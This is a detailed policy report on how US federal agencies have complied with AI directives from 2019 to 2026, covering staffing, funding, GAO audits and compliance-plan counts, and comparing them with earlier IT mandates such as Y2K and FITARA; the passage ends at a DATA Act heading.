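# Can US Federal Agencies Carry Out AI Safety Directives? Staffing, Funding and Reporting in the Compliance Record

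## How an AI directive reaches a federal agency

Federal AI directives are binding instructions on artificial intelligence that Congress, the president and the White House budget office give to federal agencies. The tasks range from naming a responsible official to testing the most capable commercial AI models. Since 2019, agencies have completed many of these tasks late, only in part or not at all. The reasons matter because a new AI safety law would probably give the same agencies more work. The obvious candidates are too few staff, too little money and badly designed reporting. Judging between them requires knowing what an agency had to do, who told it to do so and who could later revoke the instruction.

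### Statutes, executive orders and memoranda

An AI directive is a statute, an executive order or a memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB). OMB is the White House office that turns laws and orders into instructions for agencies and reviews their budgets.

Statutes last longest. Only Congress can change one, by passing another, though it often writes an end date into the text.

An executive order is a written instruction from the president. In *Executive Orders*, an introduction for members of Congress, Richards (2021) traces its legal force to either the president's own powers under Article II of the Constitution or a power that Congress has delegated. A valid order has the force of law and stays in effect after the president who signed it leaves office, but the next president can revoke it at once, for any reason, by signing another. Richards follows one rule, on notices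 about union membership in federal contracts, through four administrations. George H. W. Bush issued it in 1992, Bill Clinton revoked it in 1993, George W. Bush reinstated it in 2001, and Barack Obama revoked it again in 2009.

Congress can override an order that rests on delegated power, refuse to fund it, or write its terms into a statute so that later presidents cannot revoke them. Congress rarely overrides an order, since a president who supports it can veto the bill. Adam Warber's 2006 book, which Richards cites, suggests that Congress has modified fewer than 4 percent of executive orders.

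An OMB memorandum is a letter from OMB's director to the heads of agencies. *OMB Memoranda*, a guide for federal chief information officers, describes these letters as instructions and implementation guidance for management priorities or legislation. They set practical details such as dates, job grades and templates. OMB can withdraw one memorandum by issuing another, without a vote in Congress, so these details can change quickly. For example, agencies must name chief AI officers to coordinate their AI use and manage its risks. *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young, 2024) required smaller agencies to choose someone at grade 15 or above on the federal pay scale. A year later, under a new president, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025) lowered the minimum to grade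 14.

The AI in Government Act of 2020 requires OMB to give agencies guidance on AI. OMB must update it by April 2027 and then every two years until 2037, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a catalogue by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress. Each administration still decides most of what goes into the guidance memorandum.

### The offices in the middle

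OMB is involved in almost every step. Its main functions include the president's budget, the clearance of executive orders and draft legislation, the review of regulations, and management initiatives across government (Riccard, Brass and Schwemle 2023, *Office of Management and Budget (OMB)*). When the White House follows its usual procedure, OMB circulates a draft order to the agencies concerned, which can object if they are unable to do what it requires. Presidents have issued important orders without that step. OMB also examines agencies' requests for money, so an agency that needs more people for an AI task must ask the office that set the task. Young told agency heads to cover the costs of her memorandum from current resources or to request more through the budget process. Riccard and colleagues also note that OMB's duty to carry out the statutes Congress passes can conflict with its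 role as the president's agent.

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's central personnel office, has a small role in the AI directives, but one that directly affects staffing. It has listed programs that rotate employees between federal jobs and identified how these could increase the number of employees with AI expertise. It also works with the National Science Foundation on scholarships that require students to do AI work for the government for a period afterward.

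The General Services Administration (GSA) helps agencies buy and build technology. Its AI tasks include creating purchasing guides and an internal website where agencies can share contract language and negotiated prices.

The Commerce Department does the technical work, mainly through its National Institute of Standards and Technology, which develops AI standards and a risk management framework that companies may choose to adopt. Commerce also houses CAISSI, which tests frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of the day). CAISSI began as the US AI Safety Institute and has changed its name twice.

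GAO is outside this chain because it belongs to Congress. It can examine what agencies did and recommend changes, but agencies may disagree. In December 2023 it made 35 AI recommendations to 19 agencies, and ten of them agreed. GAO also cannot count on central offices to cooperate. For the 2025 catalogue, officials at OMB and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy declined to meet GAO's auditors. The science office sent written comments, but OMB did not respond to the draft.

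### The sequence since 2019

The main directives on the government's use of AI fall within six years.

| Date | Directive | Main tasks | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | Executive Order 13859 | Treat AI as a priority in research and development, and budget for it | In force as of July 2025 |
| December 2020 | Executive Order 13960 | Follow common principles for government AI; list AI uses every year | In force as of July 2025 |
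| December 2020 | AI in Government Act | OMB issues guidance; agencies publish plans to follow it; GSA runs an AI Center of Excellence | In force; the Center's mandate ran to December 2025 |
| December 2022 | Advancing American AI Act | OMB requires inventories of AI uses and sets safeguards for AI contracts | In force; the inventory duty lasts five years from February 2023 |
| October 2023 | Executive Order 14110 | More than 100 requirements, among them chief AI officers | Revoked January 2025 |
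| March 2024 | OMB memorandum M-24-10 | Name chief AI officers, publish compliance plans, manage risks to rights and safety | Replaced April 2025 |
| April 2025 | OMB memorandum M-25-21 | Keep the officers, plans and inventories; apply minimum practices to high-impact AI | In force as of mid-2026 |

"High-impact AI" in the last row means AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect rights or safety. The White House's list of OMB memoranda, which runs to late June 2026, includes no successor to M-25-21.

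The change of president in January 2025 affected each legal form differently. Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 on January 20. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, which called for OMB to revise the memoranda it had issued under Biden. The order (Federal Register, 2025) also gave White House advisers 180 days to write an AI action plan, which came out on July 23, close to the deadline. The statutes did not change. M-24-10, which was based on both the statutes and Biden's order, stayed in effect for another ten weeks, during which agencies had to prepare to comply with a memorandum they knew would be revised.

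### One requirement, from order to agency

The AI use case inventory, an agency's annual public list of what it uses AI for, has passed through all three legal forms.

Section 5 of Executive Order 13960, which Trump signed in December 2020, required agencies each year to list their current and planned uses of AI, except classified and sensitive ones, and to check existing systems against the order. The order did not cover defense and national security systems. It also exempted independent regulatory agencies, such as the Securities and Exchange Commission, which the president controls less directly.

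Two years later Congress put the inventory into law. Section 7225 of the Advancing American AI Act directs OMB's director to require agencies to keep inventories, share them with one another and publish them as far as law and security allow. The act also defines "agency" more broadly than the 2020 order did, and Vought notes in a footnote that its definition includes the independent regulators.

OMB then decides what an entry must contain. Starting with the 2024 inventory, Young told agencies to mark the uses that affect safety or rights, and to describe the risks and how they managed them. Vought kept the inventory annual. Every agency except the Defense Department and the intelligence community must send its inventory to OMB and post a public version, following OMB's separate detailed instructions. Each agency's chief AI officer maintains the inventory and depends on program offices to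 disclose the AI systems they are running.

The requirement to keep an AI inventory has a stronger legal basis than the requirement to have a chief AI officer, the official who keeps it. If a president revoked the 2020 order, the 2022 Act would still require agencies to keep an inventory until early 2028. The government-wide requirement for chief AI officers came from Biden's order and outlasted it because OMB's memoranda repeated the requirement. GAO's mid-2025 catalogue cites only M-25-21 as its source. If that memorandum is the only basis, OMB could end the requirement by issuing a new one.

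### Ninety-four requirements

GAO reviewed five laws, six executive orders and three OMB memoranda and found 94 AI requirements that were current in July 2025 and applied across the government or had government-wide effects. Of these, 51 apply to agencies in general. OMB is responsible for 15, Commerce and its advisory committee for 10, the White House science office for 9, the National Science Foundation for 5, GSA for 3, and the Executive Office of the President for 1. The count excludes completed tasks and requirements that concern only a single agency's own work.

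The total counts legal provisions, so it overstates the number of separate tasks. The inventory alone accounts for at least three entries, one each from the 2020 order, the 2022 Act and M-25-21. Another entry is for a White House committee to give technical advice to the National Council for the American Worker, which no longer exists; GAO kept the entry because the 2019 order behind it is still in effect. GAO also lists compliance plans, the public documents in which agencies explain how they will follow OMB's memorandum, as due every year, but under Vought's text they are due every two years.

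GAO's table gives no due date for 30 of the 51 requirements for agencies in general. Some of these have an indirect deadline. For example, the individual risk practices for high-impact AI are undated, but agencies had until April 3, 2026 to document that they had put them in place. Many others, such as looking for research partners outside government, have no deadline at all.

### The government's own AI and everyone else's

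Most of these directives concern AI that agencies buy, build or use. Vought states that M-25-21 governs only agencies' own use of AI, creates no rights or obligations for the public, and does not apply when an agency regulates AI outside government. An agency could therefore comply fully without knowing what a commercial developer is about to release.

Other directives require agencies to deal with companies, and some also cover the government itself. Biden's executive order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, called for responsible use of AI in both government and consumer-facing industries. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed in June 2026, directs agencies to harden federal systems against AI-enabled risks and to work with the private sector on AI security, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial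 Intelligence* (2026).

A president can order an agency to list its software, but making a company hand over a model for testing requires either the company's consent or a statute that lets some agency demand it. Executive orders usually affect private individuals "only indirectly," according to a 1957 House committee report that Richards quotes.

Purchasing is one such indirect route. In July 2025 Trump ordered agencies to buy only large language models, the systems behind chatbots, that meet two "unbiased AI principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Agencies must also write these principles into contracts. The order affects only developers that want federal business. It also depended on guidance from OMB, due by November 20, 2025. The White House's list dates that memorandum December 11, three weeks late and after a government shutdown that had ended on November 12.

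### "Super Intelligence"

On September 29, 2026, Trump issued Executive Order 14434, which directs agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in letters, websites, reports and other non-statutory documents. The law firm Wiley Rein (2026), in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”*, explains that the order changes the terminology but not the scope of federal law. The order uses the definition in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, under which AI is a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives set by people. The term can therefore now refer to a spam filter in a federal document, although in the tech industry "superintelligence" usually means a hypothetical intellect beyond human ability.

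Existing statutes, regulations and contracts keep the old wording. The president's science adviser must propose a new legal definition, within 60 days according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026), but only Congress can enact one. About ten weeks after the order, Giella (2026) found in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that officials were mostly complying and that department websites still used both terms. The State Department's page on Pax Silica, an initiative to secure the AI supply chain, calls it the department's flagship effort on "Super Intelligence" and then uses "AI" four times. Anyone searching federal documents from late 2026 onward will need to use both terms.

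## How compliance is counted, and what the counts show

Estimates of how fully agencies have carried out AI directives differ widely. One count put compliance at 12 percent and another at 100 percent. The counts covered different requirements at different agencies, and some were based on internal records while others relied only on public websites. The figures therefore can't be read as a trend without first checking what each one counts.

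### A line-by-line count

Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023), in *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, made the first systematic count of compliance. They split the 2019 and 2020 executive orders on AI and the AI in Government Act into separate requirements, one for each action the text orders ("shall publish", "shall consider"), and recorded the office responsible and any deadline for each.

They sorted the requirements into three types. A "time-boxed" requirement, such as a report due within 90 days, has a date. An "open-ended" requirement calls for a definite product but sets no date. An "ongoing" requirement, such as one that agencies "shall pursue" an objective, usually has neither a date nor a definite product.

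The researchers then searched public sources in October and November 2022 and gave each requirement one of three marks. "Implemented" meant that public evidence showed the result had been achieved, even if late. "Not implemented" usually meant that a deadline had passed with no public sign of the result. "Not known" covered the rest, often because nobody had to report on the task publicly. The researchers resolved doubtful cases in the agencies' favor. For tasks with a deadline, the last two marks overlap, because the written rules allow either one when there is no public evidence.

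Adding up the tables in their appendix gives the following totals. They leave out one requirement that was not yet due.

| Type of requirement | Implemented | Not known | Not implemented | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a deadline | 7 | 12 | 7 | 26 |
| Open-ended | 1 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| Ongoing | 4 | 11 | 0 | 15 |
| All | 12 | 26 | 7 | 45 |

Agencies verifiably completed about the same share of tasks with a deadline (27 percent) as without one (26 percent). All seven recorded failures were tasks with deadlines, but this is weak evidence about the effect of deadlines, because a task without one is very hard to fail.

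### Which figure holds

The paper reports its main result inconsistently. According to the abstract, fewer than 40 percent of the requirements were verifiably in place. The main text gives 11 of 45, "or roughly 27 percent". The summary table lists 27 percent under "Not Implemented" and 16 percent under "Implemented".

The appendix lists 12 implemented requirements, with nine from the 2019 order, two from the 2020 order and one from the AI in Government Act. The main text also leaves 12, because it counts seven of the 45 requirements as not implemented and 26 as unconfirmed. Twelve of 45 is 27 percent, while 11 would be 24 percent. The figure of 11 is therefore a mistake. The outer headings of the summary table are also swapped. As printed, the table shows two-thirds of the Act as implemented, although Lawrence and colleagues write that agencies met none of its four deadlines.

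"Fewer than 40 percent" is true but imprecise. Across all three directives, the figure was 12 of 45, or 27 percent, as of November 2022. The wording goes back to an earlier version of the study, *Implementation Challenges to Three Pillars of America's AI Strategy* (2022), from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). It may be based on the 2019 order alone, for which the share was 39 percent.

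Even the correct figure counts requirements as implemented when they were met late. OMB's memorandum on regulating AI, for example, came out more than a year late. The count also gives every requirement the same weight, as the researchers acknowledge. The AI in Government Act required OMB to issue a memorandum on acquiring and using AI by the fall of 2021, and required agencies to publish plans for following it six months later. Because OMB had not issued the memorandum, agencies had nothing to plan for, and the one missed step was counted as two failures.

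### What "unknown" can mean

More than half of the requirements, 26 in all, were classed as "not known". The implementation rate would have been 84 percent if agencies had completed all 26, and 27 percent if they had completed none of them.

Some of this work may have been done but not made public, because it was sensitive or because nobody thought to publish it. Other requirements have no endpoint, so no document could prove, for example, that an official has "considered" AI often enough. In some cases, the agency did not do the work.

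GAO audited many of the same requirements a year later, using agencies' documents and interviews with officials, so its findings can serve as a check on the public search. Three of them change a mark:

- Lawrence and colleagues recorded as not implemented a plan that OPM owed Congress by May 2021, on creating a federal job category for AI work. GAO found that OPM had sent the plan in December 2021. Under the researchers' own rules, a late plan counts as implemented.
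- They marked as unknown OPM's list of job-rotation programs. GAO found that OPM had not produced it by September 2023.
- The same goes for a report on using those programs to spread AI expertise.

With these corrections, the count becomes 13 implemented, 24 unknown and eight not implemented. The verified rate barely changes, to 29 percent. Three cases are too few to predict how the other unknowns would turn out, but they show that a public search can be wrong in both directions.

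### GAO's 2023 audit

The audit, published in December 2023, covered 23 of the 24 CFO Act agencies, the large departments and agencies named in the Chief Financial Officers Act of 1990. GAO left out the Defense Department because it had recently reported on AI there. (Defense had by then fully implemented none of the ten recommendations in those reports.)

GAO compared each agency's records with up to six requirements. Five were to prepare an AI use case inventory, publish it, plan how to keep it up to date, name a responsible official and, in some cases, describe the agency's powers to regulate AI. GAO could not yet assess the sixth, a plan for following OMB's guidance on using AI, because the guidance did not exist. Ten agencies met every requirement that applied to them and 12 met some. The remaining agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, was exempt from the 2020 order.

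Seven of the ten agencies appear to have reported their AI use inaccurately or incompletely. The Department of Housing and Urban Development and the Small Business Administration reported that they used no AI, which left them with little to do except name an official. Lawrence and colleagues found strong evidence that both did use it. GAO found gaps or errors in the inventories of five more (Energy, Labor, State, Veterans Affairs and the Agency for International Development). State's inventory included 15 entries that the department later decided were not AI. GAO scored the existence of an inventory separately from its quality, so these agencies still got full marks.

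That leaves three agencies that met every requirement, reported using AI and gave complete information on each use: the Justice Department, the National Science Foundation and the Social Security Administration. An inventory with complete entries can still omit some uses. In 2022, Lawrence and colleagues noticed that Social Security's inventory left out an anti-fraud system for which the agency had already published a privacy assessment, though the system was apparently still being rolled out.

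All 23 agencies had named an official, and all 20 that reported using AI had an inventory. Ten of the 12 partially compliant agencies had not finished a plan for updating the inventory and retiring AI systems that were inconsistent with the 2020 order. The plan was the only one of these steps that could have led someone to switch a system off.

A directive can be counted as "implemented" even if it didn't cause the agency to act. GSA got credit for its AI Center of Excellence, which it had set up in 2019, a year before Congress required it. The 2020 order told OMB to post a public roadmap of its planned AI guidance, but OMB had not done so when GAO drafted its audit. Then Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which happened to list OMB's upcoming tasks and deadlines, and GAO accepted that order as the roadmap.

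### Four of 35 recommendations

GAO made 35 recommendations. Fifteen were to correct agencies' inventories, 14 were to produce the missing agency plans, and six concerned government-wide tasks at OMB, OPM and the White House science office. Agencies had implemented four of the 35 by July 2025, according to GAO.

GAO's status notes for each recommendation show four already closed in the summer of 2024, at the same three agencies, so it seems that no more were closed in the following year. One of the four was the OMB roadmap, and Trump has since revoked the order that served as that roadmap. Two were the overdue OPM tasks on rotation programs. The last was a Transportation Department plan on regulating AI.

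Agencies had given GAO completion dates for 15 of the open recommendations, none later than January 31, 2025. Some agencies may have finished the work without satisfying GAO. The Environmental Protection Agency told GAO that it had updated its inventory but didn't provide a copy. GAO found gaps in the inventories that Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs provided. Meanwhile, OMB changed its instructions for inventories, and then the administration changed. Agencies proved to GAO that they had carried out four of the 35 recommendations, so four is the minimum number they completed.

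Agencies did better on an earlier set of recommendations. In 2021 GAO asked 13 agencies to start tracking which outside facial recognition systems their employees used in investigations. GAO reports that ten had done so by November 2023. These agencies had ten months longer than those in the 2023 audit, and their task was narrower and easier to verify as complete.

### Thirteen out of thirteen

By contrast, GAO reported in September 2024 that agencies had fully implemented all 13 of the Executive Order 14110 requirements it checked. The trade publication MeriTalk quoted Kevin Walsh, the GAO director responsible, as saying, "It was a good news report." GAO made no recommendations, which he called rare.

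GAO chose the 13 requirements because they were due by the end of March 2024, affected AI management and hiring across the government, and had clear deliverables, so they were not a random sample. The last criterion excluded vague, continuing duties, which accounted for 11 of the 26 unknowns in the 2022 count. Stanford HAI's *Tracking U.S. Executive Action on AI* lists 150 distinct requirements in the order, so GAO tested only about 9 percent of them. Government Executive (2024) names the six central offices responsible for the 13: the Executive Office of the President, OMB, OPM, the White House science office, GSA and the US Digital Service. The result therefore doesn't show how the Agriculture Department or the Treasury was doing.

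It does show an improvement at the central agencies, OMB and OPM, which had both missed AI deadlines under the earlier directives. OMB issued the guidance it owed under the 2020 Act in March 2024, two and a half years after the Act's deadline, in the memorandum that Biden's order called for. GAO still kept its recommendation open because OMB had not given agencies the plan template that the Act also required.

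### The White House's count and the outside trackers

The White House made the broader claim that agencies had missed no deadline under Biden's order. Wang, Suzgun and colleagues (2025) note in *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* that outside groups had more trouble verifying this.

The most detailed outside record is the tracker that Stanford HAI kept with two other Stanford centers. For each requirement, it lists the status according to the White House, the status according to the responsible agency, and what outsiders could verify. A White House fact sheet did not count as proof. The centers labeled requirements without conclusive evidence "not verifiably implemented", which is more careful than the "not implemented" used in 2022. Three months into the order, Stanford HAI (2024) judged that the government was moving quickly and more openly than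 under earlier AI orders.

The columns differ on one of the order's most important safety provisions. Commerce had until January 28, 2024 to require developers of the most powerful models to report on their training, the security of their model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) and their safety test results. The next day the White House declared this done, saying Commerce had compelled the reports under the Defense Production Act, which gives the government certain powers over industry for national defense. Stanford HAI marked the item "in progress" because Commerce had not disclosed which companies had to report, and because the task required the department to keep collecting and evaluating information. By the end of May the trackers had found no further conclusive evidence. They gave the same mark to the requirement that owners of large computing clusters report them.

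Both verdicts are defensible, because Commerce had evidently begun to act by the deadline, but outsiders could not tell whether any company had sent in a test result.

Agencies could also easily meet some deadlines without changing anything yet. By the same date, Commerce had to propose a rule requiring American cloud providers to report foreign customers who train large AI models. Commerce proposed one, and the White House recorded the requirement as implemented. This was accurate because the order had asked only for a proposal, but cloud providers would not have had to report anything until Commerce made the rule final.

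Stanford HAI last updated the statuses on June 18, 2024, and closed the tracker after Trump revoked the order. Stanford HAI never scored the results of tasks due on July 26, 2024, such as the guidelines for red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave), so the tracker can't be used to check the White House's claim for those deadlines.

### From 12 percent to 86 percent

The best-known sign of progress comes from Wang and colleagues, who found that only 12 percent of covered agencies had published an Agency AI Plan under the 2019 order, while 86 percent of large agencies published a compliance plan, or a statement that they did not use covered AI, under OMB's 2024 memorandum. The two figures are not directly comparable because the first is a share of covered agencies and the second is a share of large agencies.

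| What was counted | Published | Agencies | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency AI Plans, November 2022: all agencies probably covered | 5 | 41 | 12% |
| Agency AI Plans, November 2022: CFO Act agencies among the 41 | 5 | 19 | 26% |
| Compliance plans or statements, October 2024: large agencies | 30 | 35 | 86% |
| The same 35 agencies, by the September 2024 deadline | 22 | 35 | 63% |
| Compliance plans, October 2024: CFO Act agencies | 24 | 24 | 100% |
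| Compliance plans or statements, October 2024: all parent agencies | 55 | 86 | 64% |

The figure of 41 agencies in the first row is an estimate. The White House had never published a list of who had to write an Agency AI Plan, so Lawrence and colleagues at Stanford assumed the requirement covered the cabinet-level agencies with regulatory powers, the independent regulators and the Agency for International Development. GAO applied the same requirement to seven agencies in 2023 and found that three (43 percent) had met it. One of the three was the Justice Department, for which Lawrence and colleagues had found no public plan.

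The 35 agencies in the 2024 figure are the 24 CFO Act agencies and 11 other independent agencies with at least 1,000 employees. They are the agencies most likely to have the staff for such a task and to have OMB's attention. Across parent agencies of all sizes, counting each department and its bureaus as one, the rate was 64 percent. Of the 55 documents behind that rate, 13 were statements that the agency had no AI use to plan for. These count as compliance because OMB's memorandum allowed them.

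A fairer comparison is limited to the 19 CFO Act agencies that appear in both studies. Five of them had published an Agency AI Plan by November 2022, a year and a half after its deadline. All 19 had published a compliance plan by October 20, 2024, less than a month after its deadline. So the largest agencies did improve, by about as much as the difference between the two well-known figures.

Large agencies became much better at publishing a document that OMB had asked for, but the figures do not show that they became any more ready to regulate companies. An Agency AI Plan had to identify the statutes under which the agency could regulate other people's AI, the information it collected from companies and the rules it was considering, whereas a compliance plan covers the agency's own AI.

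### What the plans contain

The Energy Department's Agency AI Plan has "None" under each of its five headings. The plan from the Department of Health and Human Services identifies 11 statutes that could support AI regulation, 32 active collections of AI-related information, ten regulatory barriers and four planned regulatory actions. Each counts as one published plan. Energy may have had nothing to report, but its plan doesn't show whether anyone checked. In GAO's 2023 audit, Energy was among the ten agencies that had met every requirement, while Health and Human Services was not because it had no plan for updating its inventory.

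The 2024 compliance plans contain more information. Wang and colleagues scored all 42 against 18 criteria from OMB's template for agencies, which they reconstructed from wording that recurred in several plans. Some of their results follow.

| Content of the compliance plan | Plans (of 42) |
|---|---|
| Mentions an internal AI governance body | 37 |
| States what the body should achieve | 32 |
| Explains in detail how it will achieve this | 14 |
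| Describes a process for collecting AI uses from the whole agency | 31 |
| Explains how the inventory will cover every use | 23 |
| Reports internal guidance on generative AI | 25 |
| Reports safeguards and oversight for generative AI | 14 |
| Details how those safeguards work | 9 |

Agencies more often reported that something existed than explained how it worked. Nearly nine in ten reported a governance body, but only a third explained how it would do its work. Some plans describe specific controls. The Social Security Administration had blocked most employees from using outside generative AI services to keep sensitive data from leaking. The State Department required a person to review everything that generative AI produced.

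The publication figures can't rule out paper compliance, in which an agency produces the required document or appointment without evidence of changed practice. A compliance plan is an agency's own account of what it intends to do, and the researchers who scored the plans judged only the text. They didn't visit agencies to check whether the governance bodies met. A template makes the problem worse in one way, by helping an agency finish a respectable document quickly. The appointments have the same weakness. By October 2024, 94 percent of the large agencies had publicly named a chief AI officer, but most of these officers already had another senior job. Lawrence and colleagues warned that tracked measures stop being reliable signs of what they were meant to measure once they become goals in themselves.

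The documents are still useful because auditors can hold an agency to a written commitment. The nine agencies that explained their generative AI safeguards gave auditors far more to check than the 28 that reported none.

Better evidence would be test results, error rates, or a record of AI systems that the agency changed or retired. The risk controls that agencies had to document for high-impact AI by April 2026 come closer to this, as do a few early inventory entries. Lawrence and colleagues cite one from US Citizenship and Immigration Services, about a model that predicts which fingerprint submissions will fail. The agency estimated that the model could catch 98 percent of rejected submissions and might have prevented 42,763 extra appointments in 2020, but that it would require retaking prints in 11 percent of encounters. In its entry on software that prioritizes tips, the FBI says that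 it can test the code and audit its performance, but gives no results.

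## Four earlier technology mandates and how they fared

The record on AI is short, and much of it consists of plans and appointments. Agencies have a longer history with other technology mandates, some of which had results outsiders could check. Four of these mandates differed widely in funding, supervision and outcome: the year 2000 computer conversion, a 2014 law on managing information technology, a 2014 law on publishing spending data, and a 2021 order to keep detailed security logs.

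### The year 2000 conversion

Many older programs stored the year as two digits, so they would have read 2000 as 1900. Agencies had to list their mission-critical systems, plan how to convert them, and finish the conversion and testing before January 1, 2000, a deadline nobody could extend. These are the steps in GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Crisis*, a guide for judging whether an agency was ready.

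Each agency repaired its own systems, using its own staff and contractors. In February 1998 Bill Clinton set up the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion to coordinate the agencies and put John Koskinen in charge. Koskinen had been OMB's deputy director for management from 1994 to 1997 and had worked with every agency during the 1995 government shutdowns. He says in Government Executive's *The Response to the Y2K Challenge Offers Lessons for the Pandemic* (2020) that he may also have been the only person willing to take the job.

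The Year 2000 conversion cost far more than OMB first expected. Estimated federal costs rose from $2.3 billion in February 1997 to more than $8 billion in 1999, according to GAO's testimony *Year 2000 Computing Challenge*. Congress covered part of this in October 1998 with about $3.35 billion in emergency funds, a third of it for defense. Agencies also postponed other programs and technology projects to finish the conversion.

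OMB reported to Congress every quarter on each large agency's progress. A House subcommittee under Stephen Horn, a California Republican, turned the figures into public letter grades. It gave the government as a whole an F in June 1998 and a B+ in November 1999.

In May 1997, agencies reported that 21 percent of their mission-critical systems were ready for the year 2000. OMB put the share at 92 percent on March 31, 1999, its target date for finishing, and at 99.9 percent that December. Part of the rise came from agencies reclassifying, merging or retiring systems, which cut the number counted as mission-critical from more than 8,000 in late 1997 to about 6,000 two years later. Some systems did fail in January 2000, but most of the failures were minor, agencies fixed or worked around nearly all of them, and few affected the public.

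GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (2000) credits the effort's success to sustained oversight by both parties in Congress, leadership and regular reporting within the executive branch, and partnerships with states, companies and other countries. GAO was part of that oversight, so it had some interest in crediting it. The immovable deadline probably mattered too, and few AI directives have anything like it.

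### FITARA and its scorecard

Congress passed the Federal Information Technology Acquisition Reform Act (FITARA) in December 2014 to improve how agencies buy technology, reduce duplication and save money. It covers the 24 CFO Act agencies, though much of it does not apply to the Department of Defense. Agencies' chief information officers had to certify that projects were being delivered in small increments, rate the risk of each investment and look for waste every year. Agencies also had to consolidate their data centers.

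Many chief information officers lacked the standing to do this. When a House subcommittee first checked, 12 of the 24 did not report to the head or deputy head of their agency. By July 2022, 16 reported directly, six partly and two not at all, according to the hearing transcript *FITARA 14.0* (House Committee on Oversight and Reform, 2022).

Congress created no special fund for FITARA, which was supposed to save money. A 2017 law later let agencies put savings into working capital funds and use them to replace old systems.

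The reporting was unusually visible. From November 2015 the House issued a scorecard twice a year, with a letter grade for each agency, and usually held a hearing on it. GAO helped compile the grades. Harris and Franks (2022), in *Information Technology and Cybersecurity*, a GAO testimony, describe steady improvement:

- Seven of the 24 agencies had a C or better on the first scorecard. All 24 did in December 2022, though only half had an A or B.
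- Three agencies had a complete, regularly updated inventory of software licenses when the subcommittee began grading it. All 24 had one by December 2020.
- Fifteen agencies failed the data center measure in 2015. All 24 got an A in December 2021.

The tenth FITARA scorecard, in 2020, was the first that every agency passed, with one A, nine Bs and 14 Cs (GovCIO Media, *FITARA Reaches Milestone as All Agencies Get Passing Scores for First Time*).

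Vaughn Noga, chief information officer of the Environmental Protection Agency, told the subcommittee that he used the grades to drive priorities and investments. He was speaking to the people who graded him, so he may have overstated their influence, but his account is plausible because a publicly reported D may help an official argue for money for an unglamorous repair.

Agencies' grades improved, but Harris and Franks testified that the government still had difficulty buying, building, managing and securing its technology systems. Agencies had fully implemented about 76 percent of the roughly 5,400 recommendations GAO had made on these subjects since 2010. About 1,000 were still open, more than 700 of them on cybersecurity. The implementation rate is far higher than for GAO's 2023 AI recommendations (four of 35), but agencies had up to 12 years to carry out the older ones.

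Some of the grades also depended on agencies' self-reporting. The risk measure used chief information officers' own ratings, published on a website called the IT Dashboard. In GAO's report *IT Dashboard*, published in October 2026, auditors compared the ratings of 53 investments with the agencies' own risk documents. They agreed with 27 ratings, saw more risk in 24 and saw less in two. Agencies had not updated 21 of the 53 ratings on time.

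### Counting data centers

The data center campaign produced FITARA's most tangible results, though it began before the law. By August 2016, the 24 agencies had closed 4,388 of their 9,995 data centers (GAO 2017). Four departments (Agriculture, Defense, Interior and Treasury) made 84 percent of the closures. GAO found that by August 2020 agencies expected their total savings since fiscal year 2012 to reach $6.24 billion. Agencies reported these figures themselves, but the 2014 law provided for GAO to review their inventories and plans every year.

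In June 2019 OMB narrowed the definition of a data center to exclude server closets, telecom closets, single print servers and similar small facilities, arguing that closing them had saved little and might cost more than it was worth. OMB had a point about efficiency, but GAO objected on security grounds (Route Fifty, *Latest data center guidance may have increased security risk, watchdog says*, 2020). Agencies would stop reporting on the risks at more than 2,000 small facilities, and an attacker can get in through an unsecured server whether or not it appears in an inventory. By GAO's next annual review, agencies had dropped about 4,500 facilities from their lists. AI inventories raise the same problem of deciding what counts.

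OMB also changed how agencies measured underused servers, telling each agency to write its own definition and count the servers that met it. According to GAO's *Data Center Optimization*, the definitions varied widely, and agencies no longer had to report how heavily they used their servers.

Because of these changes, the move from 15 Fs to 24 As in December 2021 overstates agencies' progress, though they did close thousands of data centers and save billions of dollars. Gerry Connolly, the Virginia Democrat who chaired the subcommittee, said agencies had met closure targets they had set for themselves. The agencies were also working from a shorter list than in 2015.

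### When the grades fell

In July 2022, eight agencies' overall grades fell, one rose and 15 stayed the same. Defense dropped from a C+ to a D+. As MeriTalk (2022) reported, most of the decline came from changes to the scorecard.

The subcommittee had retired the old data center measure, which had been giving every agency an A. The cybersecurity grade changed too. It had combined inspectors general's assessments with progress toward White House goals, but the Biden administration had stopped publishing the progress figures, which left only the assessments. Ten agencies failed. Connolly blamed the administration. Jody Hice, the subcommittee's senior Republican, called the new cyber grades "of little value" because the progress figures were missing. Five months later, every agency again had a C or better, after the subcommittee had dropped another measure, on whom chief information officers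 report to.

The scorecard also depended on who controlled the House. MeriTalk reports that the new Republican majority stopped issuing it in 2023. Connolly, by then in the minority, published his own versions and discussed them with agencies at roundtables. Government Executive's *Agencies contend with new metrics, another missing hearing for IT acquisition reform* (2024) reports that he complained at one roundtable that some Republicans had abandoned the scorecard. The last version came out in September 2024, and Connolly died the following year.

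FITARA is still in force, and GAO has credited it with $31.4 billion in savings. In November 2026, Congressman James Walkinshaw, Connolly's former chief of staff, called on the incoming Democratic majority to bring the scorecards back (Wakeman, 2026, *Walkinshaw wants congressional oversight to include FITARA reboot*). A revived scorecard would need new data on risk. OMB announced in April 2026 that it would replace the IT Dashboard but gave no date for the new system.

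### The DATA Act

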